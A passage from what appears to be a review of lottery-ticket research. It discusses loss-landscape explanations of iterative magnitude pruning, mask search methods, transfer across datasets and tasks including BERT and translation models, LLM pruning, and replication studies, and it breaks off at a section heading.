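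They also found limits to the idea of a single basin, so it is safer to say that successive solutions lie in the same region. Solutions from successive rounds were separated by small angles when batches were large, but were almost at right angles with 128 images per batch. Barrier-free lines joined successive solutions only at medium sparsities.

An IMP mask doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will reach the same minimum. In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), IMP subnetworks of a three-layer convolutional network settled in two separate minima under different training noise, as the dense network did. Subnetworks whose masks were chosen with distilled data, a small synthetic substitute for the training set, settled in a single flat basin.

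Maene and colleagues conclude that IMP could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network, and that the tickets' existence is not evidence that sparse networks can train from scratch. The experiments support this for IMP but, as Maene and colleagues acknowledge, don't rule out another method finding good subnetworks without a dense solution.

### What the mask adds at the rewinding point

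To investigate why a mask made at the end of training helps weights from near the beginning, Paul and colleagues examined the loss landscape along the lines between the trained networks of successive IMP rounds. They used test error as the height of the landscape and ran ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

When ResNet-20 rewound to step 2,000, successive solutions had no barrier between them at the higher sparsities for as long as they matched the full network. A barrier appeared at the sparsity where matching failed. When it rewound to step 0 or 250, successive solutions neither matched nor connected. Paul and colleagues explain a successful round as follows:

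1. Training ends at a point in a low-error region.
2. Pruning moves the network into a thinner slice. In early rounds the pruned network is still inside the low-error region, but in later rounds it lands outside.
3. Resetting moves the surviving weights back to the rewinding point, within the new slice.
4. Training returns to the low-error region, this time at a point inside the thinner slice.

So the mask identifies a slice that still passes through the region the full network has already reached, whereas a random mask of the same size may give a slice that misses it. If training within a slice reaches the region, the slice must meet it. But a failed run doesn't show that the slice misses the region, because SGD may have failed to reach the place where they meet.

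Step 4 also requires training to reach the same region after the mask shifts its starting point. To test this, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction, as far as the mask moves them, and then trained them. Whenever IMP could find a matching network, the trained copy was also linearly connected to the previous solution. This is a stronger form of stability than stability to SGD noise because it covers a change in the weights themselves.

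On ImageNet, each matching solution connects to the next without a loss barrier, but a barrier separates the earliest from the last. The low-loss region therefore curves, and a series of small moves within it can take the network a long way. After ten rounds of pruning, a ticket retrains to a solution close to the ninth round's, which may be quite far from the dense network's.

### Why pruning works in small steps

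One round can remove only so much, and Paul and colleagues derived an approximate limit from the shape of the ground. Suppose the landscape around a trained network is a bowl with curvature λᵢ in direction i, and an increase of ε in the loss is acceptable. The acceptable area then extends a distance

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

from the bottom in each direction, far along flat directions and only a little way along steep ones. Pruning moves the network a distance R from the bottom. An earlier theorem about random slices gives the number of dimensions a slice through the new point needs if it is to meet the acceptable area. With D weights before the round and a fraction f removed, the slice has (1 − f)D dimensions, and the condition becomes

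f < (1/D) · Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

The right-hand side is an average over all directions. A flat direction, with rᵢ much larger than R, contributes nearly 1, and a steep one contributes nearly 0. In an invented example with ten directions, eight have r = 3 and two have r = 0.1. Pruning can then remove up to 72% of the weights if it moves the network by R = 1, but only up to 40% if R = 3.

One-shot pruning fails because of this limit. Deleting more weights at once moves the network further, which lowers the limit. The loss landscape also gets steeper as the network gets sparser, so the limit falls from round to round.

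The formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would stop producing matching networks. Magnitude pruning could go slightly beyond that limit, because small weights tend to lie along flatter directions than randomly chosen weights do. IMP thus uses weight size alone to find some of the flat directions that Optimal Brain Damage had to calculate. Paul and colleagues do not explain why small weights tend to lie along flat directions.

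Retraining between rounds makes the next small step possible. After pruning, the smallest weights are gone, and deleting the smallest of the rest would move the network further. Both weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding produced new small weights. Fine-tuning produced fewer, and Paul and colleagues give this as the reason it fails at high sparsities. But they also switched off weight decay for fine-tuning, and weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

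Maene and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this account. After ten rounds of stable IMP, ResNet-20 had few weights near zero, as expected if small weights are deleted and the others return to their earlier values. When weight decay was removed at a batch size of 512, the network kept its accuracy to higher sparsities. Maene and colleagues' standard weight decay was a tenth of the value Paul and colleagues used for the same network, which may explain part of the difference. No experiment has compared the two accounts under the same settings.

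Paul and colleagues used their account to design a method that chooses how much to prune in each round. Before each round, the method tests deleting 10%, 20%, 30% or more of the weights and uses the largest fraction for which the training loss stays acceptable along the line from the current network to the pruned one. It always deletes at least 20%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, this reached about 9% density in 7 rounds instead of 11 with no loss of accuracy. It helped less on ImageNet, because 20% was already close to the limit in the early rounds.

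### A barrier in the training loss

SGD minimizes training loss rather than test error, and the results for training loss are different. Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, ran ten rounds of IMP on ResNet-20 with rewinding to step 2,000 and found barriers in the training loss between successive solutions.

They argue that such barriers must exist because SGD would otherwise have gone straight to the sparser solution. This doesn't follow, since SGD can stop at any point in a level region without a barrier to hold it there. The measured barriers are low enough that test accuracy hardly changes across them. At a higher cutoff, all the IMP solutions, including the dense one, lie in a single connected area, and the reinitialised network lies outside it. The dispute with Paul and colleagues is therefore mostly about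 how large a rise in loss counts as a barrier.

Saleem and colleagues also asked why the dense network doesn't find the sparse solution by itself. They measured how far they could move from a solution in random directions before the loss passed a cutoff. The table compares the solutions of rounds 9 and 10. The cutoffs differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Measured among | Average radius, round 9 solution | Average radius, round 10 solution |
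|---|---|---|
| The weights left in round 9 | 0.092 | 0.075 |
| The weights left in round 10 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

In the larger space, the sparser solution has a narrower basin than the denser one, so SGD is less likely to land there. After pruning, the sparser solution has the wider basin. Saleem and colleagues suggest that it was hard to find before pruning because the loss rises steeply along some of the directions that pruning removes.

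This explanation and the finding that IMP deletes weights in flat directions could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Paul and colleagues measured flatness around the old solution, while this explanation concerns steepness around the new one. The evidence for it comes from one network on one dataset.

### What IMP does in a linear model

In a linear model, one can prove why a weight's size is a useful guide to pruning. *Lottery Tickets in Linear Models* (Elesedy, Kanade and Teh, 2020) analyses a version of IMP that deletes one weight per round, for models that predict y as a weighted sum of fixed features.

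If the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, training sets each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature correlates with the targets. The feature that explains the data least then has the smallest weight, and IMP prunes that weight. The same holds if the features are weakly correlated with each other.

Now suppose that only k of the p true weights are nonzero and that the targets contain random noise of variance σ². Under a condition that makes the true weights recoverable from the data, IMP keeps every feature whose true weight is at least γ in size, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least

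(8σ² / γ²λ) · log(2p/δ).

Here λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, and IMP must stop before it has fewer than k weights left. With 100 uncorrelated features of unit variance, noise of variance 1 and γ = 0.5, 266 examples are enough for 95% confidence. The proof shows that noise shifts each trained weight by less than γ/2. A weight whose true value is γ therefore ends up larger than one whose true value is zero, so IMP prunes the smaller one first.

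The theorem assumes that every weight starts at zero, so its result can't depend on a lucky initialisation. With uncorrelated features, training would reach the same weights from any start. IMP can therefore find a good mask using only information about the data learned in training. The theorem can't explain why starting values matter in real networks, whose loss landscapes have many separate basins.

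### Searching for a mask before training ends

A mask may store information from training, which raises the question of whether that training has to run to the end. Arora and Teuscher partly answer this with Concrete Ticket Search, the gradient-based mask search that beat IMP on ResNet-20 at extreme sparsity.

Methods such as SNIP score each weight as if it were the only one being removed. If two weights do the same job, deleting either one has almost no effect, so both get low scores, even though deleting both does real damage. On VGG-16, the masks found by SNIP and GraSP often did worse than IMP's, even on the quantities SNIP and GraSP were designed to optimise.

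Concrete Ticket Search evaluates whole masks instead. At each step of the search, it turns the survival probability αⱼ of each weight j into a soft mask value

sⱼ = sigmoid((logit(αⱼ) + noise) / τ),

where logit is the inverse of the S-shaped sigmoid function and τ is 2/3. The values tend towards 0 or 1 but vary smoothly with αⱼ, so gradient descent can adjust all the probabilities together. A second term pushes the expected density towards the target.

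Arora and Teuscher tried six objectives, and matching the dense network's predictions worked best. The search minimises Σ q log(q/p), where q and p are the probabilities that the sparse and dense networks give to each class. The sum is zero when the two networks agree. Matching the networks' internal signals or their gradients, layer by layer, worked less well.

The table compares the best version with IMP. For ResNet-50 at the two highest sparsities, an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top three or top five predictions.

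| Network and sparsity | Accuracy measure | Concrete Ticket Search | IMP with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 98.2% | First guess | 81.7% in 7.9 min | 83.5% in 78.7 min |
| ResNet-20, 99.7% | First guess | 58.8% in 7.9 min | 55.7% in 108.3 min |
| ResNet-50, 90% | First guess | 66.3% in 20.7 h | 71.3% in 35.2 h |
| ResNet-50, 99% | Top three | 65.4% in 20.8 h | 60.5% in 59.1 h |
| ResNet-50, 99.9% | Top five | 24.2% in 20.7 h | 6.7% in 82.6 h |

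The search is more accurate than iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) at sparsities where both methods have lost a lot of accuracy. At 90% sparsity on ImageNet, IMP is more accurate by 5 points, even though it removed 54% of the weights per round to save time. IMP also remains better wherever subnetworks can still match the full network, which is the range that matters for the lottery ticket hypothesis.

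They also found that, at the rewinding point, IMP's ResNet-20 tickets resembled the dense network less than those of every other method except random pruning, in both predictions and internal signals. This held even at sparsities where IMP gave the best final accuracy. VGG-16 mostly did not show the pattern. In ResNet-20 at least, the mask seems to hold information about where training ends but little about how the network behaves when sparse training begins.

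### Lucky initialisation or stored information

The loss landscape experiments suggest that the mask, often together with rewound weights, stores part of a solution the dense network has already found. This differs from the original lottery analogy, in which some connections start with good values by chance and pruning uncovers them.

The best evidence that some subnetworks train well because of lucky starting values comes from the smallest networks. In Frankle and Carbin's XOR experiment, pruned two-neuron networks did better than fresh random ones, and only the starting values could explain the difference. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* likewise traces some learned features to places that were already nearly right at initialisation. But in that model, dense training makes those places identifiable by gradually turning their advantage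 into larger weights.

The strongest single result supporting the stored-information explanation is the repulsion experiment, in which IMP lost its advantage when it could not return to earlier solutions. Repeated pruning runs from one initialisation also kept largely different weights, which is hard to explain if the initialisation contains one fixed set of lucky weights. Adnan and colleagues made a mask partly fit another network by reordering neurons, which also lowered the loss barrier between the two dense networks. This is what we would expect if a mask marks a slice through one particular basin.

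Kumar and colleagues quantify this idea by defining a sparse network's effective parameter count as the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between its mask and the training data. This mutual information is zero if the mask is chosen without looking at the data. They prove that a sparse network can fit noisy data while staying insensitive to small changes in its inputs only if its mask depends heavily on the data. A mask has room for this information, since choosing which 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights to keep can encode up to about 180,000 bits, or roughly four per surviving weight. They assume but do not prove that pruning after training stores more information in the mask than pruning before it.

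Stored information is a better explanation than a lucky draw for deeper networks, because their rewound weights are no longer random. In small networks the two explanations overlap. The LeNet-5 tickets of Evci and colleagues started from their original random weights and still went back to the pruned solution. Those weights were lucky in that training could reach the pruned solution from them, but the mask also came from that solution.

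If the starting weights were good in themselves, a quick test at initialisation might find the tickets, whereas if the mask has to store information about a solution, some process must first extract that information from the data. Concrete Ticket Search fits the second view, since its full version spends as many epochs searching for a ResNet-20 mask as an ordinary training run takes. It also shows that the information doesn't have to come from a fully trained network, at least at sparsities too high for any known subnetwork to match the original network.

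## Results on other datasets, architectures and tasks

If a mask stores part of the solution to one task, it may be of little use for another task. Researchers have tested this by moving IMP subnetworks between datasets and between training tasks. They have also run IMP on networks that translate, play games, process text and detect objects. How to interpret those results depends on whether training starts from random or pretrained weights.

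### Transfer between image datasets

In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Yu and colleagues (2019) ran IMP on one image dataset and then trained the subnetwork on another. They used VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with six datasets: Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of places). They pruned globally for 30 rounds, at the usual 20% per round. The rewinding point k was one epoch for the four smaller datasets and three epochs for ImageNet and Places365. They gave the output layer new random weights after each transfer because the datasets have different numbers of classes.

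Subnetworks from ImageNet and Places365 transferred best. On every dataset, their accuracy was close to that of subnetworks made on that dataset, though often slightly lower. On the two large datasets, ResNet-50 lost little accuracy until only about 5–10% of its weights were left. Subnetworks from CIFAR-100 transferred better than those from CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the number of classes seems to matter as well as the number of images.

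Some of the large datasets' advantage may come from the starting weights rather than the masks. With 512 images per batch, three epochs of ImageNet are about 7,500 training steps, while one epoch of CIFAR-10 is about 100. The ImageNet subnetworks therefore started from weights that had been trained for many more steps. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10.

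The control networks were also easy to beat, because they had new weights and a mask shuffled across the entire network, which changes the fraction of weights kept in each layer. Morcos and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that shuffling the mask within layers lowered accuracy somewhat, while shuffling it across layers lowered accuracy dramatically. Part of the benefit that transfers may therefore come from keeping a suitable fraction of weights in each layer, and Su and colleagues later obtained such fractions from a formula.

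VGG-19 subnetworks also transferred between two optimisers, SGD with momentum and Adam. Subnetworks found with SGD and then trained with Adam did worse than random networks at low sparsities but clearly better at high ones. All the transfer experiments used natural-image classification datasets and kept the architecture fixed.

### Masks made without labels

Caron, Morcos and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks with Self-Supervision*, kept the images the same and changed the task. They ran IMP on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and k = 3 epochs, using self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. One task was to predict an image's rotation, as in the earlier work on ResNet-20, and another treated each image, together with its altered copies, as a separate class. They then trained the subnetworks to classify the images with the usual labels.

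Masks made without labels did as well as masks made with labels when the subnetworks started from new random weights, but clearly worse when they started from rewound weights. Rewound weights from the self-supervised tasks were hardly better than new random ones. Every version still beat randomly pruned networks by a wide margin.

The masks carried over to the new task, but the starting weights mostly didn't. Three epochs may have been too short, since rotation training had also been slow to prepare ResNet-20. The gap was small when only the first layers were pruned and grew as pruning reached deeper layers, where self-supervised tasks tend to produce poorer features. Training on only a tenth of the images, with labels, gave better starting weights than rotation training on all of them.

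Caron and colleagues also tested the trained features by fitting a linear classifier to the pruned network's output. Deleting up to 90% of the weights did not reduce the quality of the features on three image datasets. The pruned network keeps its trained weights, so this is a result about compression.

They warn that random pruning starts at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10. By the end of ordinary training, 84.5% of the weights in their VGG-19 and 80.3% of those in their ResNet-18 had shrunk to zero without any pruning. Magnitude pruning up to that point changes nothing, but random pruning also deletes nonzero weights, so it looks worse, and the disadvantage carries over to higher sparsities. They corrected for this by removing the zeros first and then pruning the remaining weights at random.

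### Bayesian networks

The warning may apply to *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which used CIFAR-10 throughout. It reports that sparse versions of ResNet-18, VGG-11 and a small image Transformer, all with k = 0, matched the dense networks down to about 10% density in almost all cases. Only the Transformer's result is good evidence of winning tickets, because the controls came close in ResNet-18 and VGG-11. The error bars come from repeated predictions by the same trained network, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

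A Bayesian network learns a mean μ and a spread σ for each weight, so there are several ways to rank weights for pruning. If two weights have mean 0.2 and spreads of 0.4 and 0.05, the score |μ|/σ is 0.5 and 4, so the more uncertain weight is pruned first. The score √(μ² + σ²) is 0.45 and 0.21, so the more certain weight is pruned first. Ranking by |μ|/σ worked about as well as ranking by |μ| alone, while ranking by √(μ² + σ²) did badly, especially in the Transformer.

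Bayesian training is slow. A faster method is to run IMP on an ordinary network, then copy the mask and weights into a Bayesian one for a final training run. This nearly matched full Bayesian pruning for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, but the Transformer lost accuracy in the transfer. Based on the reported run times, 20 ordinary runs of VGG-11 plus one Bayesian run take about 5.5 hours, compared with 24 hours for 20 Bayesian runs.

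### Translation

Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) applied IMP to text and games in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*. They trained every network from random weights and pruned globally at 20% per round. They counted a subnetwork as successful if it beat a randomly initialised one of the same size, which is a lower standard than Frankle and Carbin's requirement that it match the full network.

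The largest network Yu and colleagues tested was Transformer Big, an English-to-German translation model with 210 million weights. With 67% of its weights deleted, it scored 28.9 BLEU, against 29.3 for the full network (the paper also gives 29.2), which is a small loss at a moderate sparsity. In a smaller version, Transformer Base, rewinding the weights to step 1,000 of 50,000 helped, and iterative pruning helped more. Yu and colleagues think an earlier Transformer experiment by Gale and colleagues found no advantage over random subnetworks because it used neither method.

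These comparisons depend on which weights can be pruned. Embeddings, the tables that turn each word into a list of numbers, make up a large part of a translation model. When pruning included the embeddings, random subnetworks of Transformer Base performed fairly well. When it covered only the attention and fully connected layers, they got worse much faster as sparsity increased, while the IMP subnetworks declined slowly. Random subnetworks can evidently lose many embedding weights without harm, so a given sparsity is less demanding when the embeddings are included.

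In *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020) tested a Transformer with 60 million weights on WMT 2014, a standard set of translated sentences. They set k at step 25,000 of 500,000. The table gives English-to-German BLEU scores, averaged over two runs. "Gradual" pruning deletes weights during a single training run. In the last column, all surviving weights in a layer start with the same magnitude and keep only their signs.

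| Sparsity | Gradual | IMP, k = 0 | IMP, k = 25,000 | Signs only, k = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 26.4 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| 60% | 25.9 | 24.9 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| 80% | 24.8 | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 |
| 85% | 23.9 | 22.3 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 90% | 22.9 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 21.6 |

Brix and colleagues describe their method as successful up to 85% sparsity, meaning only that it did about as well as gradual pruning. At 85%, both scored about 3 BLEU points below the full network. IMP with rewinding stayed close to the full network's score up to about 60% sparsity, where it scored 39.0 on English to French, compared with 39.3 for the full network. With k = 0, it scored lower than gradual pruning at every sparsity.

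Their rewinding also differs from the usual kind. Each round returned the weights to step 25,000 of the most recent sparse run instead of the original dense run, so the early training accumulated. After the eight rounds needed for 80% sparsity, the starting weights had been through 200,000 steps, or 40% of a full run. Only the first rounds therefore started from weights that could reasonably be called "early in training". The weights also grew in every round, and some exceeded 100 in the 98% sparse model.

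The last column supports Brix and colleagues' claim that signs matter more than values. Up to 70% sparsity, networks with uniform magnitudes did at least as well as those with the rewound values. Random signs at 50% sparsity lowered the score from 26.7 to 24.6. The signs they call "initial" come from the rewinding point, after at least 25,000 steps of training, so the result is closer to the later finding that learned signs are enough than to Zhou and colleagues' finding about signs at initialisation.

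The Transformer result still conflicts with the one for ResNet-20, where the signs from step 500 were not enough on their own. Step 500 is less than 1% of the way through training, compared with 5% for the Transformer, so more of the Transformer's signs may have settled by that point. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Transformer.

### Language modelling from scratch, and games

Yu and colleagues also pruned a language model, a network that predicts the next word. The model was a two-layer LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, trained on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. When they reset the remaining weights to their values at the end of the first of ten epochs, they could prune up to 90% of the weights with no noticeable rise in prediction error. Resetting to the initial values (k = 0) made the results only slightly worse. One-shot pruning did much more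 damage, and its subnetworks were worse than random ones once it had removed 80% of the weights.

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its training data change as it improves. Yu and colleagues tested three simple control problems and nine Atari games, with 20 rounds of pruning, k = 1 epoch out of 20 or 25, and three repetitions. IMP subnetworks beat randomly initialised ones on the control problems and in most of the games, but the size of the benefit varied widely:

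- In Assault, Seaquest and Berzerk, it was large.
- In Breakout and Centipede, it was slight.
- In Krull, there was none, because even random subnetworks did well with about 1% of the weights left.
- In Kangaroo, the full network had failed to learn. The IMP subnetworks learned something but remained far from good play.

All the Atari games used the same network and training settings, which were poorly suited to some games. The results show that IMP's advantage extends beyond labelled data, but they provide little evidence about how sparse a well-tuned game-playing network could be.

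### Pretrained language models

BERT is a Transformer that is pretrained to fill in missing words in a huge body of text, then fine-tuned on a small labelled dataset for a particular task. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, ran IMP on the 110-million-weight version during fine-tuning, deleting 10% of the remaining weights in each round. Each round reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values, which they defined as k = 0.

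They found matching subnetworks for all ten fine-tuning tasks, at sparsities from 40% to 90%. The table gives examples, each at the highest sparsity where they found a matching subnetwork for that task. A subnetwork counts as matching if its score came within one standard deviation of the full network's. Scores are per cent correct, except for question answering, which uses a measure of word overlap.

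| Task | Sparsity | Full BERT | IMP mask, pretrained weights | Random mask, pretrained weights | IMP mask, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| Are two questions the same? (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 |
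| Filling in missing words | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 |

The controls scored far lower, so these sparsities are not trivial, except on WNLI, a tiny dataset on which IMP also reached 90% sparsity. Full BERT scored 54.9% on WNLI, below the 56% from always giving the more common answer, so matching its score doesn't show that the subnetwork learned the task.

Chen and colleagues call these subnetworks winning tickets and describe the result as a return to the original hypothesis. But the subnetworks start from pretrained weights. BERT was pretrained for a million steps without pruning, whereas fine-tuning on MNLI takes about 37,000. If both stages are counted, the rewinding point is 96% of the way through training, far too late for even the revised hypothesis. The result shows that fine-tuning can be sparse, but it does not show whether BERT could have been pretrained with 30% of its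 weights.

Replacing BERT's weights with random ones erases everything the network learned in pretraining, so a drop of 20 points is not evidence of a lucky initialisation. In LeNet, the same control only replaces one random initialisation with another. Shuffling BERT's pretrained weights within each layer gave similarly poor results, with 70.1% on MNLI.

Rewinding to later points did not notably help, and on RTE, a small dataset, it lowered the score by about four points. This fits the idea that rewinding gets a network past an unstable early phase, since pretrained weights are probably well past it.

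Transferring masks between tasks gives the best evidence that they contain general information. On every other task, masks from the missing-word task at 70% sparsity performed as well as that task's own mask. Most other masks transferred poorly, though those from larger datasets did better. Chen and colleagues call the missing-word mask "universal", but none of their masks matched full BERT at 70% sparsity on tasks such as question answering.

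### Good, random and bad parts of BERT

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared pruning individual weights with structured pruning, which removes entire attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and fully connected blocks. They pruned a fine-tuned BERT until its score fell to 90% of the full model's, then reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and fine-tuned again.

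The researchers compared these "good" subnetworks with random ones of the same size and with "bad" ones built from the deleted parts. Most of the good subnetworks kept more than half the model, which left too few deleted parts to build a bad subnetwork of the same size. The researchers filled the gap with randomly chosen surviving parts, so these bad subnetworks share some parts with the good ones.

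In "When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning", the good subnetworks from single-weight pruning mostly matched the full model's score, the random ones did worse and the bad ones did worst. With structured pruning, the random subnetworks did about as well as the good ones. Even the bad ones averaged 67 points over the nine tasks, level with older language networks and 16 points above the bad subnetworks from single-weight pruning. The title's claim therefore holds only for structured pruning. Prasanna and colleagues also found that the surviving attention heads differed largely between random initializations of the output layer, and that most heads had similarly low importance scores. They chose and tested the masks on the same examples, which favours the good subnetworks.

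### Object detection

Object detectors usually begin with pretrained weights too. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Object Recognition*, Girish, Maiya and colleagues (2020) pruned networks whose backbone, the main part of the network, was a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, the networks kept their full accuracy at 80% sparsity when drawing boxes around objects, tracing their outlines and locating points on the human body. Girish and colleagues compared the pruned networks with the dense network and with backbones pruned on ImageNet.

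Those ImageNet backbones did much worse on COCO. A detector with 80% of the weights in its ResNet-50 backbone deleted (37% of the whole network) scored 31.0 in average precision, against 38.5 for the dense one. On Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset, the same kind of transfer lowered the score by only 0.1, from 71.2 to 71.1. Morcos and colleagues had found that ImageNet subnetworks worked on every dataset they tried, but they tried only classification datasets. A mask that transfers well between similar tasks may still delete weights that a harder, different task needs.

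As with BERT, rewinding to a later point in training made little difference until the learning rate dropped. One-shot pruning did better than iterative pruning. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell most for small objects and rare categories, which was not visible in the average.

### Large language models

Current methods for pruning large language models drop rewinding altogether. One such method is ETAPS, which Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues published in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* in October 2026. It starts from the fully trained model and deletes weights in 32 stages. Each stage removes the weights with the lowest product of current size and average gradient size. Between stages, ETAPS trains a small, fixed number of the surviving weights and leaves the others at their pretrained values.

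The experiments covered six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, at sparsities from 50% to 90%. At every sparsity, ETAPS beat ELSA, the previous best method for extreme sparsity. The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and includes two altered versions of ETAPS. The measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. The dense model has a perplexity of 5.47.

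| Sparsity | ETAPS | All deletions at once | Ranking by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.66 | 6.54 | 6.71 |
| 70% | 10.99 | 11.47 | 12.06 |
| 90% | 20.98 | 34.17 | 32.64 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Gradual deletion makes no real difference at 50% sparsity but helps considerably at 90%. Image networks show a similar pattern, with iterative pruning overtaking one-shot pruning as sparsity increases. Deleting in four stages achieves most of the gain, with a perplexity of 22.04. Ranking weights by size, as IMP does, is also nearly as good at 50% sparsity but much worse at 90%.

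None of the versions pruned with ETAPS matches the dense model, even at 50% sparsity, where perplexity is 22% higher. At 90% sparsity, the perplexity of the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 rises from 3.32 to 11.69. The extra training uses about 67 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining. Like other methods that prune trained weights without rewinding them, ETAPS doesn't test the lottery ticket hypothesis, so these results aren't evidence against the hypothesis.

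A real test would require rewinding a language model to an early step of pretraining and repeating the rest of pretraining after every round. Reaching 11% density would take 11 pretraining runs. Chen and colleagues ran IMP on BERT's pretraining task, but each round started from the finished pretrained weights and lasted only 10,000 steps. In the studies described here, the largest network trained from random initialization and pruned using IMP with rewinding is Yu and colleagues' Transformer Big, a translation model with about a thirtieth as many weights as LLaMA-2-7B. Their two-layer LSTM is the only one in these studies that was trained this way on language modelling.

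## Which results replicate across codebases, and why some do not

"Replication" can mean rerunning the original code, writing new code for the same experiment, or testing the claim on other networks, datasets and training settings. The best-known failures to replicate lottery tickets came from testing the claim in new settings. Groups that stayed close to the original settings have mostly reproduced the original results.

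### Running the same code again

Repeating a pruning experiment with the same code can give different results, because training involves chance. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, pruned a CIFAR-10 network to a sixteenth of its size and got 88% accuracy with one random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) and 61% with another. The difference came from the random selection of examples for each batch. This was an extreme case, close to the size at which accuracy collapses, but the smallest winning tickets are also close to that size.

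The original pattern replicates for LeNet on MNIST. Fladmark, Justesen and Sajjad (2023), in *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks*, repeated some of Frankle and Carbin's experiments with OpenLTH, a lottery ticket framework from Facebook Research. One-shot and iterative pruning gave similar accuracy until about half the weights were gone, after which iterative pruning did better, most clearly beyond 90% sparsity. The experiments continued for 25 rounds, until 0.4% of the weights remained. Random pruning began to lose accuracy at about 68% sparsity and collapsed after 95%, ending at 20% accuracy.

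The collapse happened because random pruning eventually left each output neuron with at most one of its 100 incoming connections, while magnitude pruning left each with at least 21. The earlier, gradual decline is better evidence that the choice of connections matters. Fladmark and colleagues did not test whether the starting weights matter, because they did not draw new ones for their masks.

They also tried Fisher pruning, which estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were deleted. The estimate is half the squared weight times the weight's average squared gradient. A weight of 0.5 with an average squared gradient of 0.02 scores 0.0025, while a weight of 0.1 with an average of 1 scores 0.005, so Fisher pruning would remove the larger weight first. Fisher pruning was nearly as accurate as magnitude pruning on the standard LeNet and seemed slightly better on wider versions, which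 suggests that the result does not depend on one exact pruning rule.

### An MNIST reproduction that stops too early

Chameleon's *Reproducing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2025) is a packaged LeNet experiment that users of the Chameleon research cloud can run. Each of its five trials has five pruning rounds, and each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights. According to its summary, the sparse networks reached accuracy comparable to the dense network's.

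Five rounds leave 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the weights, which is too many to test the hypothesis. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, reinitialised LeNets kept the full network's accuracy until about 21% density, two rounds later. Fladmark and colleagues' randomly pruned networks only began to lose accuracy at about 32%. So at 33% density, reaching full accuracy doesn't distinguish a winning ticket from a reinitialised or randomly pruned network. Learning speed might, because Frankle and Carbin's reinitialised networks learned more slowly with each round, but the summary covers only accuracy. Testing the hypothesis would require a few more rounds and a reinitialised control.

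### A rewrite of the retraining experiments

The clearest replication using new code concerns retraining methods rather than winning tickets. In *Reproducibility Study*, Szymon Mikler repeated Renda and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding, writing his own TensorFlow 2 code from the paper alone. His CIFAR-10 results agreed with theirs to within 1%, and fine-tuning again did worst. He had to carefully choose some settings that the paper left out, and those choices may have made agreement easier to reach.

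With 89.3% of its weights deleted, ResNet-110 reached 93.74% accuracy with learning rate rewinding, 93.73% with weight rewinding and 93.32% with fine-tuning. These differences are smaller than the 1% margin, so the matching order of the methods is better evidence of replication than the matching numbers. Mikler reported the median of two to twelve runs, using more runs where the methods were close.

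Mikler then tried a Wide ResNet with 11 million weights, which Renda and colleagues had not tested. Here learning rate rewinding lowered accuracy even after mild pruning. Iterative pruning did much worse, because it repeats mild pruning many times and each round lowered accuracy further. Deleting 20% per round instead of his usual 30% did not help. Mikler suspected that a large network overtrains and then makes a poor starting point. Gadhikar and Burkholz later found that learning rate rewinding shrinks batch normalisation multipliers over successive rounds, which is another possible explanation.

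The results of the original experiment replicated when the code was completely rewritten, but the advice to use learning rate rewinding everywhere failed on a different network. Mikler left out the ImageNet and translation experiments because of the compute they required. The CIFAR experiments alone took about 536 GPU hours.

### The dispute over the original starting weights

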